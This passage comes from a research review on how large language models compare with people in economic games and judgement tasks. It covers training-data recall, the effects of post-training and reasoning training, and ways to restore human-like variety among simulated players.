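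A model that passed all four in a famous game, without a prompt encouraging human-like behaviour, would count against the proposal. Human-like errors in a new game would also count against it, if researchers had first checked that the game was absent from major public training datasets.

Teo anticipates the objection that a prompt can make models act like people, and replies that the models are then retrieving examples of human behaviour. But if models can retrieve both human behaviour and solutions, retrieval alone does not predict which they will produce. In the altered ultimatum game, Qwen3-32B had a threshold of 30, a human value, without being asked to act like a person.

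Another objection is that reasoning models do calculate. Teo accepts this but argues that their errors should differ from people's, because the models are limited by computing budget and context length, whereas people's limits include working memory and attention. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) offers evidence that models reason in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where they had distinct styles and adapted to their opponents. The adaptation is the stronger evidence, because models with different training could show different styles through recall alone.

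Teo later concluded from the Qwen2.5 experiments that models pick a level of reasoning to suit the type of game. This conclusion is easier to reconcile with Qwen2.5-32B's choice of 44.4 in the beauty contest at every temperature. But it predicts less, because Teo does not explain how a model comes to associate a type of game with a particular level.

Bin Tareaf describes SILICA as carrying out Teo's test with new games, but an ultimatum game with one changed payoff is still close to the original. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that minor variations on a known task might reasonably count as contamination. SILICA shows whether a model can adjust a familiar answer, not how it plays a game unlike anything in its training text.

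### Famous judgement questions

Recall can explain a gap between strategic games and judgement tasks only if it affects the two differently. The training text contains both kinds of task, as well as psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could accurately recall items from four widely used questionnaires and understood how to score them.

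Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested recall of classic psychology experiments. Bose either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. The table shows four effects in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
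|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The framing figure is the difference in the share of safe choices between gain and loss wording. The anchoring figure measures how far estimates follow an irrelevant number, with 1 meaning they follow it completely. The sunk-cost figure is the increase in the share of decisions to continue a failing project when money has already been spent on it. The conformity figure is the share of answers that agree with a group that is plainly wrong about the length of a line.

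Familiar content alone produced almost none of these effects, although the experiments are among the best known in psychology. Naming the experiment produced framing and conformity effects. The conformity effect was weaker with invented content, which is consistent with the model partly recalling the original experiment. The framing effect was stronger with invented content, so the model cannot simply have repeated the textbook percentages. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and applied this to a new story.

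Anchoring followed a different pattern. The model ignored the anchor when it knew the answer, but followed it when asked about an invented quantity. Following it may be reasonable in that case, since the anchor was the only information available. These results come from one model, and the framing comparison uses only one textbook story and one invented story.

Recall can differ between models on the same task. When Bose named the conformity experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time with the lines from the textbook version but 4% with invented symbols. gpt-oss-120B conformed 97% of the time with the lines and 86% with the symbols.

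Recall affects both kinds of task, so it cannot explain a gap between them on its own. It may help models more on judgement questions, because a remembered correct answer stays correct if the numbers are the same, while a model that plays a remembered equilibrium can lose a beauty contest. This could explain why a model answers judgement questions well and plays games badly, but not why it would resemble people more on judgement questions, since many people get those wrong.

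## How post-training and reasoning training move play away from human play

A base model and the post-trained model built from it have learned from almost the same text, so recall of published experiments cannot easily explain why they behave differently. Post-training rewards conduct that human raters approve of, and reasoning training rewards correct solutions to problems. Either can move a model's play away from human play, and they do not always move it in the same direction.

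For the disease question, both kinds of training favour the answer 8.3%. In the dictator game they may conflict, because raters are likely to prefer an assistant that shares, but keeping everything earns the most. The average human gift lies in between, so a model can give either more or less than people do on average.

### Predicting people before and after post-training

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game.

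In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In each of the persuasion game's 20 rounds, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message to a buyer. The seller profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller propose prices, and either can walk away with no gain. The fourth kind comprises the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, using the records of the 195 people who played against GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

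For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far, then used Aher and colleagues' method to calculate the probability it assigned to each permitted answer. They scored the model by the correlation between its probability of accepting, buying or cooperating and whether people had actually done so. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

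The table also includes two kinds of task without any history: single rounds of 2,416 different two-player games, and 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
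| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues kept 235 of the 480 possible comparisons from the repeated games. They excluded a pair of models from a game if either model put too much probability on answers the rules did not allow, or if neither model predicted people even moderately well. The base models' lead held under every threshold the researchers tried.

The prompt format does not explain the result either. Base models normally receive plain text, while post-trained models normally receive text with chat markers. When both models in a pair received plain text, the base model still won five times as often as the post-trained one, and it did slightly better when both received the chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models still led by 105 wins to 3 when the models were asked to predict what a human would do.

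The win count ignores the size of each margin. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, it was only 0.04 and 0.11. The wins are also not independent, since Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, but base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

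Shapira and colleagues argue that post-trained models predict people's choices well where people behave roughly as theory recommends, and badly where they bluff, retaliate and respond to what has already happened. In the one-round games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. The models' predictions correlated with it less, at an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models, so a shift towards theory would have improved predictions in these games.

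The first rounds of the longer games provide a check within the same data because they have no history. Post-trained models won the first round of bargaining by 61 to 32, then lost the later rounds by 82 to 4. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but margins this small could easily arise by chance.

More simply, history may help base models because it includes the person's earlier choices, and a model trained only to continue text may be better at continuing that person's pattern. Shapira and colleagues do not determine which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

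### How a reward changes probabilities

The proposed mechanism comes from a standard form of post-training. Developers first train a reward model to score answers as human raters would. They then adjust the language model to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the average of log(new probability / old probability), where β sets its strength.

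At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the reward for cooperating is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4, so the model cooperates 88% of the time and defects 12% of the time. With a stronger penalty, such as a β of 2, it would cooperate only 62% of the time. If the base model instead defects only 20% of the time, a β of 0.5 reduces this to about 3%.

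The formula explains why a model cooperates too much, but a general increase in cooperation would not by itself make the model lose many of these comparisons. Correlation depends on whether a model cooperates more in the situations where people do. Suppose a base model gives an 80% chance of cooperation after the partner cooperates and 20% after the partner defects. If training rewards cooperation equally in both situations, the chances rise to 97% and 65%, and cooperation is still more likely after the partner cooperates.

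The order changes if raters object specifically to retaliation. If cooperating earns an extra reward of 1.5 only after a defection, the model's predicted probability of cooperation stays at 80% after a kind act but rises to 83% after a defection. A reward that depends on the history in this way could produce the losses that Shapira and colleagues report.

However, they did not measure any rewards. The formula describes the ideal result of one training method applied to whole answers, and developers also use other methods. The formula fits the pattern of wins and losses, but this does not show that raters' dislike of retaliation caused the pattern.

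The results also have a limited range. All 240 models have downloadable weights, because developers of closed models rarely release the base versions. The people all played against language models rather than other people, so their choices are responses to how models bargain and cooperate. Those in the first three games saw only a name such as Alice and were not told that their opponent was a model, while the others knew that they might face a machine.

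Finally, the models always predicted the next move from the real history of a person's game, so their mistakes never carried over into later rounds. This is easier than playing a whole game as a person would.

### Base models as players

Two studies of play suggest that using a base model would not be enough to make simulated players behave like humans. Teo compared base Qwen2.5 models with instruction-tuned versions in public goods games. Instruction tuning raised first-round contributions more than any other setting Teo varied. Larger models contributed less in later rounds, which is closer to the equilibrium.

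But neither kind of model reproduced the human decline, and base models of every size contributed the same amount whether or not the game had a fixed end. So a model that is better at predicting how people respond to history may not have that advantage when it has to create the history itself.

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four models play single rounds of 144 games, one for every way of ranking four outcomes for two players. A base Qwen2.5 model and its instruction-trained version made almost identical choices.

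The researchers also measured how strongly each model's internal activity represented the payoff advantage of the theoretically best action. The instruction-trained model chose that action more often when the signal was stronger, even after they accounted for the actual payoffs, but the base model did not. Post-training apparently changed how the model reached its choices but left the choices much the same, at least in this one pair.

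### Reasoning by prompt

Before the first reasoning models came out, researchers could use only the prompt to encourage a model to reason. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, did this in an ultimatum game with 100 coins. They simulated 1,000 proposers and 1,000 responders in each condition and compared them with players on the MobLab platform.

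Given only the rules, nearly every GPT-4 proposer offered 50. After the researchers added ten examples of human choices, most still offered 50 and some offered 40. When each example also included a written reason and the model had to reason in the same way, the peak at 50 disappeared and 40 became the most common offer at most settings. The most common offer in the human data is 50, so reasoning moved proposers towards the theoretical solution and away from human play.

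This was still a small step, because an offer of 40% equals the human average in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues and is far above the smallest possible offer. The researchers also wrote the example reasons themselves, so the model may have copied a style of argument instead of reasoning better.

GPT-4's responders changed more. With the rules alone, they became less likely to accept as offers rose above half, which makes little sense for a player who wants money. With examples, they accepted every offer above half, which corrected this mistake and brought them closer to theory.

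### Free-riding by reasoning models

A debated finding about people is that those who decide quickly in a public goods game contribute more often than those who take their time. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether language models show the same pattern. GPT-4o played a one-round game in which each of four players either contributed everything or kept everything. It contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered at once and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision lowered cooperation by 58%.

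The content of the steps may have influenced the result. GPT-4o generated them from the original prompt, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows this advice has a reason to defect regardless of how much it reasons.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from four developers. The table also gives rough human reference values from meta-analyses of similar games.

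| | Given as dictator (%) | Cooperation in the dilemma (%) | Contributing to the public good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 37 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

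Every reasoning model gave and cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but this did not always move its play further from human play. In the dictator game, all four gave amounts closer to the human average than their counterparts did, and DeepSeek-R1 matched it. In the dilemma, o1 and the Gemini reasoning model cooperated well below the human rate, while their counterparts cooperated far above it. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the dilemma even without reasoning training, although it gave away half in the dictator game.

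Only the Claude rows compare the same model with extended reasoning off and on, and turning it on lowered cooperation by just 4 to 6 points. The other pairs differ in their training as well as in how long they reason before answering, so much of the large drop from GPT-4o to o1 may come from o1's training.

In a further experiment, Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o contributed 95% of the time at first and o1 20%. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and the group's cooperation fell below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o.

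These mixed groups include free riders, which groups of identical copies may lack, and GPT-4o's contributions fell, as those of human conditional cooperators do. But o1 contributed more over time when its partners were GPT-4o, so it did not always defect.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game that allowed punishment. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose one of two groups and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The table compares the models with people who played the game that this one was based on. A free rider is a player who contributes at most five tokens.

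| | Average contribution | Free riders (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 0.08 |
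| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 0.60 |

People cooperate almost fully when they can punish, so the reasoning models' lower contributions in this game moved them further from human play. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. In one explanation, it wrote that free-riding is the optimal strategy when nobody can punish.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning increased across three settings. The share of free riders also rose at the highest setting, where the model's play became unstable. That setting and o1-preview had only one run each, so neither result is precise.

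Llama matched people's contributions but used almost only rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Every other model in the table also preferred rewards. Punishing someone costs the punisher a token and may look unkind, so raters' approval is a plausible reason for this preference, but the experiment did not test it.

### Expecting other people to be rational

Reasoning can also distort a model's predictions of people's choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict which of two gambles people chose in 9,831 problems.

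When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation was 0.90 when GPT-4o chose as a participant. In this experiment, both its predictions and its simulated choices were therefore more rational than people's actual choices.

With reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but the average squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160. The model became a little better at predicting which gamble more people would choose, but it predicted that everyone would choose it. If 65% of people take a gamble, a prediction of 100% picks the right gamble but is 35 points too high. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose, and those less rational predictions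 were closer to the human choices.

People also expect each other to act more rationally than they do. In another task, people saw which set of objects someone had picked and inferred what that person liked. They reasoned as if the choice had been rational, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. A simulated person who acts too rationally may therefore seem believable to a human judge. If raters share this expectation, training on their approval could also push models towards the calculated optimum, and the two pressures would be hard to separate.

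Overestimating other people's rationality can lead to worse choices in a strategic game. In the trust game, for example, o1-mini sent nothing.

### Current reasoning models

Tests in 2026 do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against programs. Players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous program, which rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, and in 18% with an extortionate program, which cooperated just enough to give its partner an incentive to cooperate.

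This is compatible with calculating, because cooperation can raise a player's own payoff when a partner will respond to it. Li and Shirado's games had only one round, which removed that reason to cooperate.

The last round separates the two pressures better, because the partner can't reward cooperation afterwards. When playing with generous programs, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more when the partner's face had shown joy at mutual cooperation than when it had shown joy at exploiting Gemini.

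The models responded to their partners more uniformly than people do. The partner program's strategy accounted for 69% to 95% of the remaining variation in the three models' cooperation, compared with 18% in people who had played the same game. This is partly because repeated runs of one model differ less from each other than people do.

De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The three reasoning models always cooperated, while older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did so only about 60% of the time. The newer models did better than the older ones even when the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning, which suggests training had improved them in other ways. De Melo and colleagues call for a test that switches reasoning on and off in one model.

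Affonso's data on 25 models include two models tested with and without their thinking modes. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 39% to 40% of choices either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of choices without thinking and 26.5% with it. Together with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these findings suggest that reasoning longer before choosing has little effect on cooperation in some commercial models. In Bin Tareaf's test of Qwen3-8B, however, step-by-step reasoning had a very large effect.

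Differences between developers were much larger. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. Anthropic's four largest models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 72%, though they played only against fixed programs, while most of the smaller models also played each other. Every developer improved its models' reasoning over this period, so better reasoning alone cannot explain why cooperation fell in OpenAI's models and rose in Google's.

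In one-round games, a reasoning model can play closer to equilibrium than people do and still coordinate like them. Ferraz and colleagues found that people choose the theoretically best action less often as games become more complex (correlation −0.44). Three models without extended reasoning showed nearly the same decline, but the decline was much weaker for the reasoning model GPT-OSS (−0.18). Its choices resembled level-2 play, while those of people and the other models resembled level-1 play.

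Ferraz and colleagues found that GPT-OSS was less human-like than the other three models on difficulty but more human-like on coordination. In games with two equilibria, where the players have to settle on the same one, GPT-OSS succeeded in 44% to 56% of pairings, compared with 47% to 53% for people and 17% to 33% for the other models.

### What the two pressures can explain

Training for raters' approval is a good explanation for why models give half in the dictator game and why they cooperate when an option is named "Cooperate". It also fits Affonso's ten-round games, where Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people.

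A tendency to choose the calculated optimum better explains o1's free-riding, GPT-5 mini's tiny ultimatum offers and some models' very low guesses in beauty contests. It also fits Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten. In judgement tasks, it fits reasoning models that maximise expected payoff. Park and colleagues' measure of hyper-rationality captures errors in this direction.

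However, because the two pressures work in opposite directions, they can easily explain almost any result afterwards. A researcher can attribute too much cooperation to approval and too little to calculation. The explanation is strongest where researchers changed only one kind of training. Shapira and colleagues came close to doing this for post-training, but their models made predictions rather than playing whole games. Most comparisons of reasoning training involve models that also differ in other ways.

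Some failures fit neither the pressure to please raters nor the pressure to earn more. When GPT-4 kept choosing football with a partner that alternated between the two options, it lost points and was inconsiderate. Asking for 19 shekels in the 11–20 game is neither kind nor especially profitable. In Affonso's data, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected. Raters would be unlikely to reward this pattern, and any opponent could exploit it.

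In some auctions, the object is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows its value, so the winner is often whoever overestimated it most. Bidders who don't allow for this pay too much, an error known as the winner's curse. Teo's survey includes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which GPT-4 made this error even while reasoning step by step. People make the same strategic error, but calculation should have prevented it in GPT-4, and raters had no reason to encourage it.

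## Too little variety among simulated players, and attempts to restore it

A reward that moves a model from cooperating 50% of the time to 88% also makes its simulated players more alike. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the standard deviation of their choices falls from 0.50 to 0.32. Less variety may do little harm in a survey if the researcher only wants the average answer. In a game, each player's payoff depends on the others' choices, so too little variety can change the result even when the average is right.

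### Why variety matters more in games

Suppose five people work on a project, each chooses an effort from 1 to 9, and the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff. If all five choose 5, the lowest effort is 5. If they choose 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is still 5 but the lowest effort is 1. A survey that reported only average effort would show no difference between the two groups.

Even a partial loss of variety distorts the outcome. A simulation that kept 60% of the spread would turn the five efforts into 2.6, 3.8, 5, 6.2 and 7.4, so the minimum would be 2.6 instead of 1. If the game repeats, the error carries over into later rounds because players respond to that minimum.

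The same problem arises in the 11–20 game. The students in Tel Aviv requested 17.1 shekels on average, and copies of a model that always requests 17 would nearly match that average. But the copies would never undercut each other, so each would earn 17 shekels. In about 32% of random pairs of students, one undercuts the other by exactly one shekel, which raises the students' average earnings to 20.3 shekels.

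Variety can matter even when the outcome depends only on the average choice, because players may differ in how they respond to the same news. In a market experiment that del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, six players forecast a price for 50 rounds and earn more for accurate forecasts. This is a form of repeated beauty contest, since the price depends on the average forecast. In one kind of market, high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more of a crop. Apart from a little random noise, the price is

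20/21 × (123 − average forecast).

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. Suppose the last price was 70. If all six players always forecast the last price, the price moves to 50.5, then 69.1, then 51.4. If three of them always forecast 60 instead, it moves to 55.2, then 62.3, then 58.9, and settles much sooner.

In the original experiment, people typically settled near 60 within ten rounds. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated each player's forecasting rule and found that people's rules varied more than the models'. In this market, all the simulated players relied mainly on the last price. That may help explain why GPT-3.5 settled slowly, although GPT-4's players were also similar to one another and settled almost as quickly as people.

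In the other kind of market, high forecasts raise the price, so bubbles can form. In one GPT-3.5 market, a bubble stopped growing when a simulated player cut its forecast by €2.50, even though it wrote that the price would rise further. The researchers attributed this to randomness in the model's answers. They had set the temperature to 1.0, the highest value they tried, but the models' forecasting rules still varied less than people's.

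*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar lack of variety in an asset market where trading among people usually leads to bubbles and crashes. Most models traded close to the asset's fundamental value, and their final portfolios varied less in value than people's.

### How much variety is missing

Huang and colleagues measured the loss of variety across nine BehaviorBench tasks by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by the standard deviation of people's answers. The table covers the seven models that ranked in the top five at either predicting individuals or matching distributions. The last column shows how far a model's average was from the human average, in human standard deviations.

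| Model | Spread as a share of people's | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur 70B | 93% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 0.26 |

The six general-purpose models produced 53% to 70% of the human spread. Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages and the least variety. Only three of the nine tasks involve games, and the others concern personality questionnaires, personality scores and age, so these figures do not show whether models lose more variety in games than in other tasks.

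Results for individual games suggest that variety sometimes disappears completely. In the dictator game, the answers of all nine closed models had exactly the same Wasserstein distance from people's answers, 25.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Such a tie is very unlikely unless all nine models gave the same answer every time, presumably giving away half the money.

Eight of the nine also tied, at 17.7, in a game with no other player. In this bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a point for each one, but earns nothing if one contains a bomb. Opening *n* boxes earns *n* × (100 − *n*) / 100 points on average, which is highest at 50 boxes. If the models always opened 50 boxes, they made the calculated best choice, whereas giving half as a dictator is the choice that raters are likely to approve of. Either pressure from the previous section can therefore lead to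 a single repeated answer.

Most general-purpose models describe the variety in people's choices more accurately than they reproduce it in their own. Huang and colleagues also asked models to state the whole distribution of people's choices. The next table compares the two methods on first-round choices, averaged over the games. Lower numbers mean a closer match to people.

| Model | Distance of its own choices | Distance of its stated distribution |
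|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| Centaur 70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

A lack of knowledge about people is therefore not the main reason the general-purpose models show too little variety. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which told the model that it was a player in an economics game and did not ask it to imitate anyone. The models may also have recalled some of the human data when stating the distributions, because the records have been public since 2024. A researcher who needs varied players for a single round could still ask one of these models for the distribution and draw simulated players from it.

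### Matching a crowd or a person

Variety can conflict with accuracy about individuals. Suppose a model knows that five people chose efforts of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 but not who chose which. If it guesses 5 for everyone, its average error is 2.4. If it draws each guess at random from the five efforts, it reproduces the distribution in the long run, but its average error is 3.2. A test of individual predictions therefore rewards a model for predicting the same choice for everyone.

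BehaviorBench's rankings show this conflict. Of the 20 models, Centaur ranked second at matching distributions but 18th at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth at matching distributions and third at predicting individuals. A model needs information that distinguishes one person from another to do well at both.

Digital twins are an attempt to supply this information by modelling each simulated person on a real one. In *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) describes a study which found that such twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. BehaviorBench found a similar shortfall in predicting how individuals play games. When models saw a person's choices in other games, the best model's prediction of that person's first choice in a new game was off by an average of 24.8 points out of 100. The lowest average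 error was 17.7 points when models saw the person's earlier rounds of the same game.

### Personas and instructions from theory

The simplest way to add variety is to give each simulated player a persona, but the results depend on the persona and the game. Personas led some of Cross and colleagues' GPT-4o agents to punish and others not to. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with the 11–20 money request game, giving players an age, income and education did not make their requests more varied.

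In *General Social Agents*, Benjamin Manning and John Horton tested which instructions make a model's choices vary in the way people's do. Without such instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 shekels in 87% of 1,000 plays of the 11–20 game. Manning and Horton wrote several sets of instructions and searched each set for the mixture that produced requests closest to those of the Tel Aviv students.

They measured fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises sharply when a model rarely gives an answer that many people choose. GPT-4o without instructions scored 2.7. The best mixture of 20 historical figures, 89% of it Julius Caesar, scored 2.16, and the best of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types scored 2.36. Ten players, each told to always pick a certain number, scored a perfect 0, because mixing such players can reproduce any distribution. But these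 players could not adapt to two variants of the game in which people choose differently, and they fit both variants worse than GPT-4o without instructions.

Instructions based on level-k theory worked much better. Eight of the ten instructions told the model how many steps ahead it reasons, or the range over which this varies. The other two told it to pick low numbers at random or to act as *homo economicus*. In the best mixture, 47% of players varied between levels 1 and 3, 34% varied between levels 0 and 5, and 11% picked low numbers at random. This mixture reduced the divergence to 0.3 in the original game, from 0.93 to 0.15 in one variant, and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other.

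Manning and Horton then ran four new games with 955 people, using smaller numbers, and points instead of shekels. The mixture reduced the divergence by between 53% and 73%. In two of the games, it predicted the new participants' choices better than the Tel Aviv students' choices did.

For a larger test, they defined 883,320 two-player games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. Both players could win the bonus in some games, but only one could in others. They drew 1,500 of these games at random, and 4,249 people each played one. The table shows how much more probability the mixture gave to people's choices than other predictions did.

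| Compared with | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, 1.5 steps on average | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 |

The gain was smallest over the crudest prediction, which treats every number as equally likely. Dividing the ratios shows that this prediction also beat the other three, and beat GPT-4o without instructions by a factor of about 1.26. When people's choices are spread widely, a prediction that concentrates on a few numbers scores very poorly whenever it is wrong.

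This is still the strongest evidence that a remedy works on games it was not fitted to, because Manning and Horton fixed the instructions months before they created the games and chose the games at random. It also suggests that GPT-4o lacks variety by default but that instructions can change this, although the researchers needed human data to find the right mixture. The test covered only distributions, since the simulated players did not represent particular people.

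The approach also reduced errors in games about dividing money, where Manning and Horton put numerical weights for motives such as self-interest into the instructions and adjusted the weights to fit human choices.

### Training on human choices

Researchers can also train a model on records of what people chose. Centaur's training data came from psychology experiments on topics such as decision-making and memory, and Socrates's came from social-science studies. Centaur's choices vary about as much as people's overall, but they are not always distributed the same way. In BehaviorBench's first-round games, its average distance from people equals that of DeepSeek V3.2, a general-purpose model without such training. Centaur was much closer to people as the proposer in the ultimatum game (a distance of 4.8) than as the player who returns money in the trust game (29.9).

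Comparing two versions of the small Socrates model further tests whether training on preferences reduces variety. One version learned by imitating examples (supervised training), and the other also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows their distances from people's first choices.

| Game | Supervised | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sender | 5.5 | 33.6 |
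| Trust game, returner | 5.6 | 22.9 |
| Public goods game | 9.0 | 25.1 |
| Beauty contest | 10.2 | 25.3 |
| Dictator game | 26.6 | 25.8 |

The supervised version was much closer to people than the preference-trained version in every role in the table except dictator and ultimatum responder. The two were nearly level as ultimatum responders (16.1 and 18.1). In the dictator game, the preference-trained version's distance of 25.8 matches that of the nine closed models, so it probably also gave half every time. These results fit the idea that preference training narrows the range of answers, and they agree with Shapira and colleagues' finding that base models predict people's play in repeated games better than post-trained models do.

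However, the supervised version was worse at predicting individuals. Given a person's earlier rounds, its predictions of the next choice were off by 30.9 points on average, compared with 22.9 for the preference-trained version. These averages exclude the prisoner's dilemma, in which the supervised version gave no usable answers.

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve both kinds of accuracy at once. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on 649,394 examples from economic games, personality surveys and summaries of scientific papers. In some examples, the models had to give a crowd's choices, and in others a particular person's.

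The match to the distribution of people's choices improved by 46% to 63%, and predictions of individual people improved by 4% to 12%. The researchers say the gains differ because a model can learn from the game alone how often people in general make each choice, but to predict one person it also has to learn how that person differs from others.

Most of the evidence for these gains comes from tests on new people playing games that the models were trained on. Huang and colleagues kept test participants out of the training data but trained and tested on the same games, except for the prisoner's dilemma, which they used only for testing. The headline gains are averages over many tasks, including surveys, so they do not show whether training helped in the prisoner's dilemma. These tests are still harder than the one that Gao and colleagues' GPT-4o passed, which used its own training examples.

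### Models that return probabilities

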